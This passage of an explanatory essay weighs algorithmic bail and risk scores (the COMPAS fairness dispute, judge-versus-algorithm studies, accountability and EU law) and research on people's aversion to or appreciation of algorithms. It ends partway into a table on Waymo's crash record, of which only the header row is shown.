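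People defend autopilots in much the same way. But bail is a morally loaded decision because it depends on whose interests or which values should prevail, not only on how to reach an agreed goal. Releasing a defendant may endanger other people, and a harmless defendant who is jailed may lose a job or a home. A judge who knew the exact risk would still have to weigh one harm against the other.

### The COMPAS dispute

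The best-known argument about risk scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial product that rates defendants from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of about 7,200 people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. It described a man with two armed robberies on his record who scored 3 and went on to commit grand theft. It compared him with a woman who had four juvenile misdemeanours and scored 8 after she and a friend took a child's bicycle and scooter. She did not reoffend.

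Two cases prove little, but the totals also showed a difference. The counts in the table come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any score of 5 or more as a warning.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those not arrested again, share flagged as higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
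| Of those flagged as higher risk, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the tool was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected that conclusion in Equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, relying on the kind of comparison in the last row, where a warning means about the same thing for either group. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the tool on similar grounds in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, arguing that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

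The two sides were measuring different things, and the tool could not have passed both tests. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with a short formula:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is the share of people who would not reoffend that the tool flags. The base rate, p, is the share of the whole group who reoffend. PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. The formula follows from counting people, so it holds for any method of flagging them.

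Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 70% of the people it flags would reoffend (a PPV of 0.7), and it misses 30% of those who would (an FNR of 0.3). But half of group A would reoffend, compared with only a fifth of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Other people flagged | 150 | 60 |
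| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500, or 30% | 60 of 800, or 7.5% |

The tool's warnings are equally reliable for both groups, and it catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result about three conditions: a given score should mean the same risk in each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who don't. Scores can meet all three only if they predict perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. They can approximately meet all three only if they come close to one of those two cases. The proof applies equally to judges who estimate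 risks in their heads.

Someone therefore has to choose which condition to give up. To lower group A's false positive rate to 7.5% while keeping warnings 70% reliable, the tool would have to miss 82.5% of that group's reoffenders instead of 30%. Another option is to set a higher cut-off for group A, but then two people with the same score could be treated differently because of their group. Chouldechova stressed that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". She thought that letting the reliability of warnings differ between groups might be the best choice in some cases.

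One condition protects the judge, who wants a warning to mean the same thing for every defendant. The other protects harmless defendants, who want to be no more likely to get a false warning than harmless people of another race. More data can show how much these claims conflict, but not which should prevail.

### How much risk is too much

Even with only one group, somebody must choose the score at which the court detains people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges, call this a normative choice rather than an empirical one. Suppose that releasing someone who then reoffends is k times as bad as jailing someone who would not have reoffended. If jail reliably prevents the offence, and its other costs are ignored, detention does less harm on average when the risk p satisfies

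p > 1/(1 + k)

Chouldechova cites estimates of k ranging from 2.6 to more than 15. If k is 2.6, the court should detain people whose risk is above 28%. If k is 15, the cut-off falls to about 6%. A defendant with a 15% risk would therefore be released if k is 2.6 and jailed if it is 15, although the forecast is the same.

Judges already disagree about how much risk justifies jail. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, a stricter judge may simply be more willing to jail harmless people in order to release fewer dangerous ones. A more accurate forecast would reduce both kinds of error, but these judges would still set different cut-offs.

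### What the record leaves out

A court learns much less from its decisions than engineers learn from an automatic landing. If a judge detains 300 of 1,000 defendants, later records show only how the 700 released defendants behaved. Nobody finds out how many of the 300 would have stayed out of trouble. Lenders have the same problem with rejected applicants.

The missing cases also bias the record in favour of detention. The figures show when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a jailed defendant would have been harmless if released. A court that detained everyone until trial would have a perfect record of preventing new offences by people awaiting trial on release, but no one could tell from that record whether it had jailed the right people.

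The outcome is also uncertain, because researchers usually count arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 40% of people in each of two districts reoffend, but the police catch half of them in one district and a quarter in the other. The recorded rates would be 20% and 10%. A score trained on those records would rate people in the first district as twice as risky, and checking it against more arrest records would seem to confirm this.

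### Judges and algorithms compared

These problems do not show that judges do better. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made the strongest case that algorithms could improve bail decisions. Courts assigned cases more or less at random to judges who differed in leniency, so the researchers could use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate how similar people detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, they tried a range of assumptions.

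By one estimate, an algorithm for bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime. It could do either while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release risky people accused of something minor and detain safer people accused of something serious.

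These results come from simulations, but other work also finds that judges overrule algorithms badly. In a large American city, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% of judges would have done at least as well by overriding at random. In a survey, the 10% who beat the algorithm gave more weight than other judges to facts it lacked, such as a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances.

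Experiments with members of the public also support this. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) found that people predicted reoffending as accurately as algorithms under the conditions of one earlier study, but less accurately on three other sets of data. The gap was especially large when people, like judges, did not learn immediately whether each prediction was right.

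Results from real courtrooms are less encouraging. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used score based on age and criminal history, in randomly chosen cases. The judge made about as many mistakes with the PSA as without it. Following its recommendations automatically would have been worse, mainly because more people who would not have offended would have had bail imposed on them.

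The PSA is a simple points system, while Kleinberg and his co-authors trained a more complex model on local data, which may explain part of the difference. The places and judges also differed. The studies suggest that a good algorithm can predict better than most judges, but not that every score in use does. If a court could use an algorithm to jail 40% fewer people with no more crime, refusing to use it would harm the people who stayed in jail unnecessarily, so objections to a reliable machine have to be strong enough to justify that harm.

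### Reasons that a defendant can contest

One objection is that the state owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom, even if its decision is correct. If a judge cites two missed court dates, the defendant can answer that he was in hospital on one of them. If he is given only a score of 8, he has nothing to answer. Passengers don't need reasons when an autopilot banks 15 degrees, because the turn takes away nothing they could reasonably demand back.

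COMPAS is open to this objection. Its score draws on 137 questions. Northpointe disclosed some of the factors but kept its calculations secret. Defendants can rarely discover the basis of their scores, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. A defendant cannot correct a wrong entry without knowing that it affected the result.

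But secrecy is a commercial choice, and not all algorithms are secret. The PSA report lists its nine inputs and the events in the defendant's criminal history that produced them. A human judge's reasoning can be harder to see, because the reasons a judge writes down may not be the real basis for the decision. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule using only two factors best matched the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants, although judges say they consider many more.

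A human decision does not guarantee a hearing either. In a Utah trial of the PSA, analysed in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), judges made the first decision from files alone. The main document was usually a paragraph or two by the arresting officer, and neither the defendant nor a lawyer could speak at that stage.

The objection is stronger when a defendant accepts the facts but disputes whether they should count. In ProPublica's analysis, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher COMPAS score, even allowing for criminal history. A 19-year-old may accept that his age was recorded correctly but argue that nobody should stay in jail for being young. The formula cannot consider that argument, but a judge, an appeal court or a legislature can. This supports a right to appeal to someone who can change the result or the rule, though it does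 not require a person to make every first decision.

### Someone to answer for the decision

Another objection concerns blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning may be unable to do either, and the machine cannot take the blame, so there may be nobody to hold responsible.

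Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon attacks soldiers who are surrendering. The programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not foresee the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, so armies should not use such weapons. A better record of hitting only legitimate targets would not answer this objection.

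Governments have yet to settle the matter. On November 21, 2026, a UN conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. More than 100 states wanted new law, but the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, they adopted a weaker mandate to draw up an instrument that may not be legally binding. That account and Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) attribute the failure to Russia, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also names the United States. The talks will continue until 2028.

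The usual reply is that people can assign responsibility in advance. Aviation rules make the captain responsible for the flight even while the autopilot is steering. A law could likewise make a court or supplier liable for a risk score's errors, even those nobody could have foreseen. After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators traced the behaviour of MCAS to decisions by identifiable people at Boeing and the FAA.

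That reply deals with compensation better than with blame. A supplier can pay for an error it could not have prevented, but that does not mean anyone did wrong. Naming a responsible person can also be unfair if that person has no real control, as may be the case for a judge with two minutes per case and a machine's score on the screen. *Neuroprediction and A.I. in Forensic Psychiatry and Criminal Justice* warns that people who work with such systems tend to hand responsibility over to them.

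Judges have not often done this so far. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that judges often override the scores, and in Virginia the scores' influence declined over time. Human judges are not fully answerable either, since a defendant in the United States normally cannot sue a judge for damages over a ruling. The responsibility gap looks manageable for simple scores with published rules, because somebody chose each rule and can defend it. Matthias's argument is stronger for systems whose behaviour even their makers cannot explain.

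### The authority to decide

Even if a machine gave clear reasons and a named official answered for it, people could still ask who gave it the right to decide. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that public decisions need a legitimate procedure as well as good results. He drew on an older objection to rule by experts, that knowing more than other people does not by itself entitle anyone to govern them. If officials adopt systems that citizens cannot understand, citizens can no longer take part in decisions or challenge them. Danaher's worry grows as the systems improve, because ignoring them becomes harder to justify.

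A natural answer is that an elected legislature can authorise the machine. Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a simulation in which courts always followed the score's recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have risen slightly, which was roughly the trade-off the legislature wanted. In practice, judges often departed from the recommendations, and when they did, they gave black defendants longer sentences. On that evidence, following the score would have carried out the legislature's democratic decision more faithfully than the judges did.

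Authorisation answers Danaher's objection only if the legislators know what they are approving. They can debate whether to accept slightly more crime in return for less imprisonment, but not a cut-off or a definition of fairness hidden inside a secret product. A majority may also approve errors that fall mostly on a minority, which is one reason for courts to review the rules as well as individual cases. Legitimacy therefore depends more on whether the people affected could have influenced a rule than on whether a machine or a person applies it.

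### The law on human involvement

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, put forward a view and contest the decision.

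The word "solely" is open to interpretation. An employee who approves every recommendation without reading it is involved in the decision but exercises little judgement. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A separate directive with a similar rule covers police and criminal courts, so Article 22 would not normally govern a bail decision.

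The EU's AI Act instead regulates how companies design the machine. Article 14 requires makers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. High-risk systems include some that predict reoffending and some that help courts apply the law.

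Article 14 is law, but companies do not have to follow it yet. An amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including those in courts and policing, will apply from December 2, 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator.

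In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq examined four possible grounds for a legal right to have a human decide: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and harm to others. He concluded that none supports a general right. People design the machine, choose its data and decide where to use it, so human and machine decisions differ less sharply than such a right implies. Huq preferred a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce.

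The bail research gives Huq some support. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a right to have a judge reconsider the algorithm's recommendation would usually have made the decision less accurate. But the COMPAS dispute shows a problem with his alternative. COMPAS was roughly calibrated in the statistical sense, yet it wrongly flagged black defendants who did not reoffend about twice as often as white defendants who did not. Enforcing Huq's right could improve the machine, but a court would still have to decide whether that disparity was acceptable, so people would still be making the value choice.

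### Values that people settle in advance

Aviation also involves value choices. Regulators decided how much risk passengers should bear when they set the limit for catastrophic failures, and they weighed fuel savings against a smaller safety margin when they let aircraft fly closer together. The autopilot does not make these choices, because people made them in published rules before the flight began.

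Courts can divide the work in a similar way. The PSA's scores come from the same formula everywhere, but each place turns them into recommendations using its own framework, which reflects local circumstances and values. The results differ widely. The table shows how often judges who had not seen the PSA decided differently from what it recommended, as a share of all their cases in each trial.

| | Dane County, Wisconsin | Four counties in Utah |
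|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release without bail, judge required bail | 9% | 53% |
| PSA recommended stricter terms, judge released without bail | 21% | 5% |

The recommendations were mostly harsher than the judge's decisions in Wisconsin and much more lenient in Utah. The frameworks, judges and defendants all differed, so the comparison cannot show which was responsible. It does show that a forecast alone does not determine what a court should do.

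Machines could also take over more of the factual work. An ordinary risk score estimates what will happen if the court releases the defendant, but not whether bail would change it. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% risk of rearrest, and bail would reduce the risk to 10% for the first but only to 38% for the second. Both get the same score, although bail would do much more for the first. The "triage scores" that Imai and colleagues propose would take into account the outcomes with and without bail. People would still have to decide how many points of risk justify requiring bail, and they would state those values openly as numbers.

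Settling values in advance works best when the cases are alike and the people affected accept the body that sets the rules. Of the seven properties that justify relying on machines in aviation, bail most clearly lacks an undisputed goal. A minimum height for landing in fog applies in the same way to everyone on board. In a bail case, a defendant may be the only carer for a disabled parent, and the framework may not cover that. A better forecast cannot determine whether the parent's need should outweigh a 30% risk of another arrest. In aviation, too, people make decisions of this kind, such as whether to land early when a passenger falls ill.

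## What do people accept when they are asked?

Whether people accept a machine doesn't show whether they should, as with the passengers who avoided empty automatic lifts. Psychologists have run well over a hundred studies comparing people's willingness to rely on machines and on other people. For ordinary predictions, which they prefer depends heavily on how the researchers ask. In matters of life and death, most participants have wanted a person to decide, though many would let a machine advise.

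### Losing confidence after a mistake

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer a human judge to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced five studies of it in *Algorithm Aversion* with an everyday example. Suppose a driver leaves the usual route to avoid traffic that is lighter than it looks, and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would think little of the mistake, but if a navigation unit had made it, many would hesitate to rely on the unit again.

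In the first study, 361 people played the part of business school admissions officers. For each of several real applicants, they read eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the applicant later ranked among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Before the main task, some participants saw how 15 of the model's predictions turned out, some saw the results of their own, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus.

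The model's predictions were far from perfect but better than people's, with a correlation of 0.53 with the true rankings, compared with 0.16. Yet participants who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among those who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves.

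The pattern also appeared in an easier task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It appeared again when participants chose between the model and a stranger, so pride in their own judgement cannot fully explain it. Of the participants who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better, but this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

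### When people prefer the algorithm

Other researchers often cite these results as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general, but Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, pointed out that participants who had not seen the model's mistakes chose it more often than they chose a person. In six experiments of their own, they found that people usually gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm.

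One experiment asked 202 people to estimate a man or woman's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the true figure. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had calculated it and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply took the average. Participants could then revise their estimates, and the researchers calculated

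weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it came from the algorithm, and 30% when it came from other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would move to 152 if the advice came from the algorithm and 149 if it came from other people.

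Logg and her co-authors found the same preference for algorithmic advice when people forecast how popular songs would be and how attractive one person would find another. Researchers who tried to guess the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite. The preference weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

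The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. In the photograph experiment, nobody saw the algorithm make a mistake before deciding how far to follow it. The experiment also compared two outside advisers, and people discount almost everyone's advice, typically moving only 30% to 35% of the way towards it when going halfway would usually make them more accurate. Someone who rejects an algorithm may therefore trust machines as much as other people, but trust themselves too much. Scholars also define algorithm aversion differently. According to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, some use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others include any basic disapproval of it.

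The type of task also matters, as the title of a 2019 paper by Castelo and colleagues, *Task-dependent algorithm aversion*, indicates. In earlier studies that Logg and colleagues reviewed, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to an algorithm's, but on logic problems they agreed more with an argument if they thought it came from a computer. Subjectivity cannot fully explain these preferences, because people also preferred an algorithm's advice when judging who would find whom attractive, which is a very subjective task.

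### A chance of being exactly right

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, proposed an explanation that could cover both navigation and bail. Based on nine studies with 4,820 participants, they argued that people choose the method they think is most likely to be almost exactly right, even if another method has a smaller average error. They suggested that the cause is diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two feels larger than the difference between one that is off by ten and one that is off by twelve.

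We can represent this simply by letting dissatisfaction grow with the square root of the error. The forecasters in this example are invented.

| | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Always off by 4 | Exactly right half the time, off by 10 the other half |
| Average error | 4 | 5 |
| Average dissatisfaction | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Anyone who wants the smallest average error should pick the algorithm, but someone whose dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error will pick the person, accepting some large errors in return for a chance of a perfect answer.

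*What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes several of the experiments. In one, people chose between models with the same average performance and the same expected earnings, and paid more for a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast. In others, the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy, but the researchers varied how predictable the outcomes were. As the outcomes became more random, the algorithm's chance of a perfect forecast fell, and participants became more likely to choose their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average. Dietvorst said people are "a little worse on average, but they could do anything". Participants apparently believed their own hunches still had a better chance of being exactly right.

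Under this theory, people would prefer machines in much of aviation. An autopilot can hold an altitude very precisely for hours, so a passenger who wants near-perfection has no reason to prefer a human pilot. Nobody can predict that precisely whether a defendant will commit another crime, so people might prefer a judge to a more accurate risk score because they imagine that an insightful judge could get this particular case right. Better algorithms would not remove that preference if the uncertainty lies in human behaviour. Dietvorst and Bharti drew the same conclusion, writing that persuading people in such domains "is not a case of waiting until technology improves" (quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*).

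People's choices also depend on which option they treat as the default. In another study, reported by Chicago Booth, people who learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal kept to their own forecasts, even though they expected the algorithm to do better. Dietvorst suggests that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether the algorithm meets a target, when they should ask whether it beats the person. When an airliner is cruising, the autopilot is the default.

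Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, tested the idea in 16 more studies. He gives the example of a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with higher numbers more likely. Forecasting the average, 3.2, minimises the squared error but can never be exactly right. The most likely result is 5. Participants in such situations tended to predict the most likely outcome, and similar preferences influenced their choices when money was at stake.

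*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, a representative survey covering uses such as credit scoring and predicting reoffending, found no sign of diminishing sensitivity to error. In at least some areas, such as wrongly rejecting suitable job applicants, respondents would accept fewer errors from an algorithm than from human experts. This may differ from Dietvorst and Bharti's findings because the survey measured how many wrong decisions people would tolerate, while they mainly studied how far a forecast missed. A court's decision to release someone can't be nearly right in the way a forecast can. Dietvorst and Bharti's theory may therefore apply less well to yes-or-no decisions than its success with numbers suggests.

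### Who should decide about life and death?

A wish for near-perfect answers cannot fully explain how people react to machines making moral decisions, because many still object when they know the machine's decision turned out well. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of people recruited online in the United States and Canada. In the first six, participants read that either a person or a computer would make a serious decision. They then rated whether it was appropriate for that decider to make the decision, whether that decider should make it, and whether that decider should be forbidden from making it. The researchers combined these ratings into an acceptance score from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest).

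| Decision | Outcome in the story | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on an injured child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Four children die and the terrorist survives | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Missile strike, repeated with two endings | Failure for half the participants, success for the others | 3.53 | 1.90 |
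| Risky surgery on an injured child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The repeated missile study had 485 participants, and each of the others had about 240. A good outcome made both the human and the machine more acceptable as decision-makers, but in the missile study it did not significantly narrow the gap between them. In the surgery stories, a machine whose decision saved the child scored about the same as a doctor whose decision led to the child's death. That comparison is rough because it comes from separate experiments with slightly different wording.

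Bigman and Gray suggested that people see machines as lacking the mind that moral decisions require. They measured two parts of a mind: agency, the ability to think and plan, and experience, the ability to feel. In the parole study, participants rated the computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience. They rated the human committee 3.88 for agency and 3.70 for experience. Five studies tested whether these perceptions could explain the aversion to machines making moral decisions. In three of them, the gap in acceptance was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for perceived mind.

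This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people who dislike a machine's decision for some other reason may also rate its mind lower. The eighth study tried to change people's perception of the machine's mind directly. Some participants heard a computer describe its emotions in an expressive voice, while others heard one say in a flat voice that it had none. Ratings of experience rose from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptance rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which was not significant. Bigman and Gray thought an emotional machine might also be unnerving, which could cancel the benefit. Or participants may not have believed that the computer had feelings.

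Limiting the machine to advice made it more acceptable. When 100 people chose who should decide about the child's surgery, 64 wanted a doctor advised by the computer, 32 wanted the doctor alone and four wanted the computer alone. Bigman and Gray treated this small study as inconclusive. The preferred arrangement is similar to the one in courts that give judges a risk score.

A higher success rate also made participants more willing to accept the computer, if they could compare it with the doctor's. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's stayed at 75%, 72% chose the computer. In a separate test, each participant rated only one decider, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. The decider's own success rate then made no significant difference to the ratings. A hospital might therefore persuade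 more patients by publishing its computer's record beside its doctors' record than by publishing the computer's record alone.

The surgery decision is also an easier case for the machine than bail, because nearly everyone wants the child to walk again, so it is clear what a success rate measures.

Bigman and Gray did not ask the same questions about decisions with no moral content, so they could not tell how much of people's aversion to machines making decisions was specific to morality. Someone who objects to a computer deciding on surgery might also object to it choosing a holiday.

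### Trusting a moral adviser

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies, with 2,604 participants, on how far people trust moral advice from machines. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to stop soldiers finding a group of people in hiding. Participants gave their own answers and then read advice from either a human expert or an AI system. Some advice was utilitarian, meaning it favoured whatever would do the most good overall, and some was based on the view that killing is wrong whatever the benefits. The reasoning was the same whether it came from a person or a machine.

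Participants trusted the AI adviser less, were less willing to rely on it again, and blamed people more for following its advice. They trusted both kinds of adviser less for recommending killing one person as a means of saving others. These differences in trust remained after the researchers controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice.

Agreement also counted for less when the adviser was a machine. The more participants agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree with that adviser about other problems. Agreeing with the AI did not raise this expectation, as if its good advice might have been a fluke. This caution is not obviously irrational, because one shared answer is weak evidence of shared values, and people may have better reasons to expect shared values in another person. The same concern does not apply to an autopilot, because a passenger can trust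 it with a heading without sharing any values with it.

The second study, with 1,030 people, added dilemmas about whom to help, such as whether to spend a week building houses for strangers or caring for a lonely mother. Participants expected AI to give utilitarian advice and were more surprised when it did not. In the dilemmas about killing, utilitarian advice reduced trust in human advisers more than trust in AI advisers, once the researchers controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice. Myers and Everett thought machines might be useful for raising options that people might avoid mentioning for fear of seeming callous.

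People may still follow a machine's moral advice as readily as a person's. In a 2023 experiment that Myers and Everett summarise, Krügel and colleagues gave people ChatGPT's advice on whether to push one man off a footbridge to save five others. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and told the rest that it came from a human adviser. The advice changed how acceptable participants found the sacrifice, equally in both groups. This experiment measured how the advice affected people's answers, whereas Myers and Everett mainly measured how people rated the adviser. A court that gave judges a machine's recommendation therefore could not assume that distrust would protect them from its influence.

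### Capable and impersonal

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to reconcile the conflicting results by combining 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than a person and the task does not seem to need personal treatment. Coders rated the decisions in these studies on both dimensions.

The table gives participants' average preference for AI over people, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that they preferred people. The figures come from the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, in an analysis that leaves out eight unusual results.

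| | Personal treatment seems unnecessary | Personal treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Results vary widely around these averages. Even when both conditions hold, the researchers' 80% range for the result in a new setting runs from −0.14 to +0.67, so some studies would still find a preference for people. The analysis also includes the experiments by Dietvorst, by Logg and by Bigman and Gray, so it organises their results rather than independently confirming them.

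MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for fraud detection and resist it for therapy and job interviews. Holding an altitude would belong with fraud detection, since no passenger needs the autopilot to tailor it to them. A defendant who is the only carer for a parent, however, wants the court to consider that personal circumstance. The article's framework would predict resistance to a risk score in that case, even if everyone agreed that the score was more accurate than the judge.

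People can also disagree about whether a task is personal. A recruiter may consider sorting applications routine, while an applicant considers it very personal, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Surveys of the people who buy or operate a machine may therefore overstate how acceptable it is to the people it evaluates. But a task can call for personal treatment without carrying moral weight. For example, people also resist film recommendations from AI, even though little depends on them.

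### Control, familiarity and imagined machines

Letting people adjust an algorithm's result can increase acceptance. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* reports that participants were more satisfied with an imperfect algorithm, and more likely to use one again, if they could change its forecasts. Being allowed to make small changes helped almost as much as being allowed to make large ones. Pilots have much more control, since they can normally disconnect the autopilot. But control that makes people comfortable does not necessarily improve the decision, as the judges who overrode accurate bail recommendations showed. If small adjustments are enough to gain acceptance, a designer could win people over with a control that does almost nothing.

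Most of this research has asked people to imagine a machine or to bet small sums on one. Bigman and Gray paid participants 20 or 30 cents for some of their studies, and no participant was making a real decision about surgery for their own child. Some of the stories described the computer as "totally lacking in emotional compassion", which might have encouraged the answer the researchers expected. They repeated one missile study without that description and found nearly the same gap, with 2.77 for the officer and 1.65 for the computer. They could not rule out different results in other cultures, and suggested that people in Japan might be more accepting because robots are more familiar there.

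The form of the question also affects the result. In Qin's analysis, the preference for AI was stronger when researchers asked about attitudes than when they measured behaviour, and stronger when each participant judged either a machine or a person rather than both. Surveys about pilotless aircraft also measure attitudes rather than behaviour. In another combined analysis, covering 76,142 people, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a modest average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They described consumers' resistance as "rapidly evolving" and often a product of the research method.

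Familiarity may explain part of that change. Logg and colleagues note that most people accept weather forecasts from computer models after decades of use. The studies in Qin's analysis date from 2000 to 2022, so most of their participants had never talked with a capable chatbot. The results are a poor guide to what people will accept once they use such systems every day.

More recent answers still vary greatly by use. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports a survey in which 589 people, representative of the American population, judged 100 uses of AI, with judgments ranging from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable. Their perceptions of risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability predicted these judgments very accurately. A good safety record could reassure people about risk and perhaps benefit, but it would not show who is accountable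 for a wrong decision.

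## Do driverless cars and general AI systems qualify in the same way?

In a driverless taxi, the passenger sets the destination and the car drives. Unlike an airliner on autopilot, the taxi has nobody on board ready to take over. General AI systems, such as the models behind chatbots, have no single task, because users can ask them for almost anything. In November 2026, some people in the AI industry were citing driverless cars as a reason to let far more capable systems make life-critical decisions. That argument depends on how good the cars' record is and on whether general systems resemble the cars.

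### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, provides more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The percentages below are from Waymo's published comparison, and the counts in the first three rows are derived from them.

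| Type of crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
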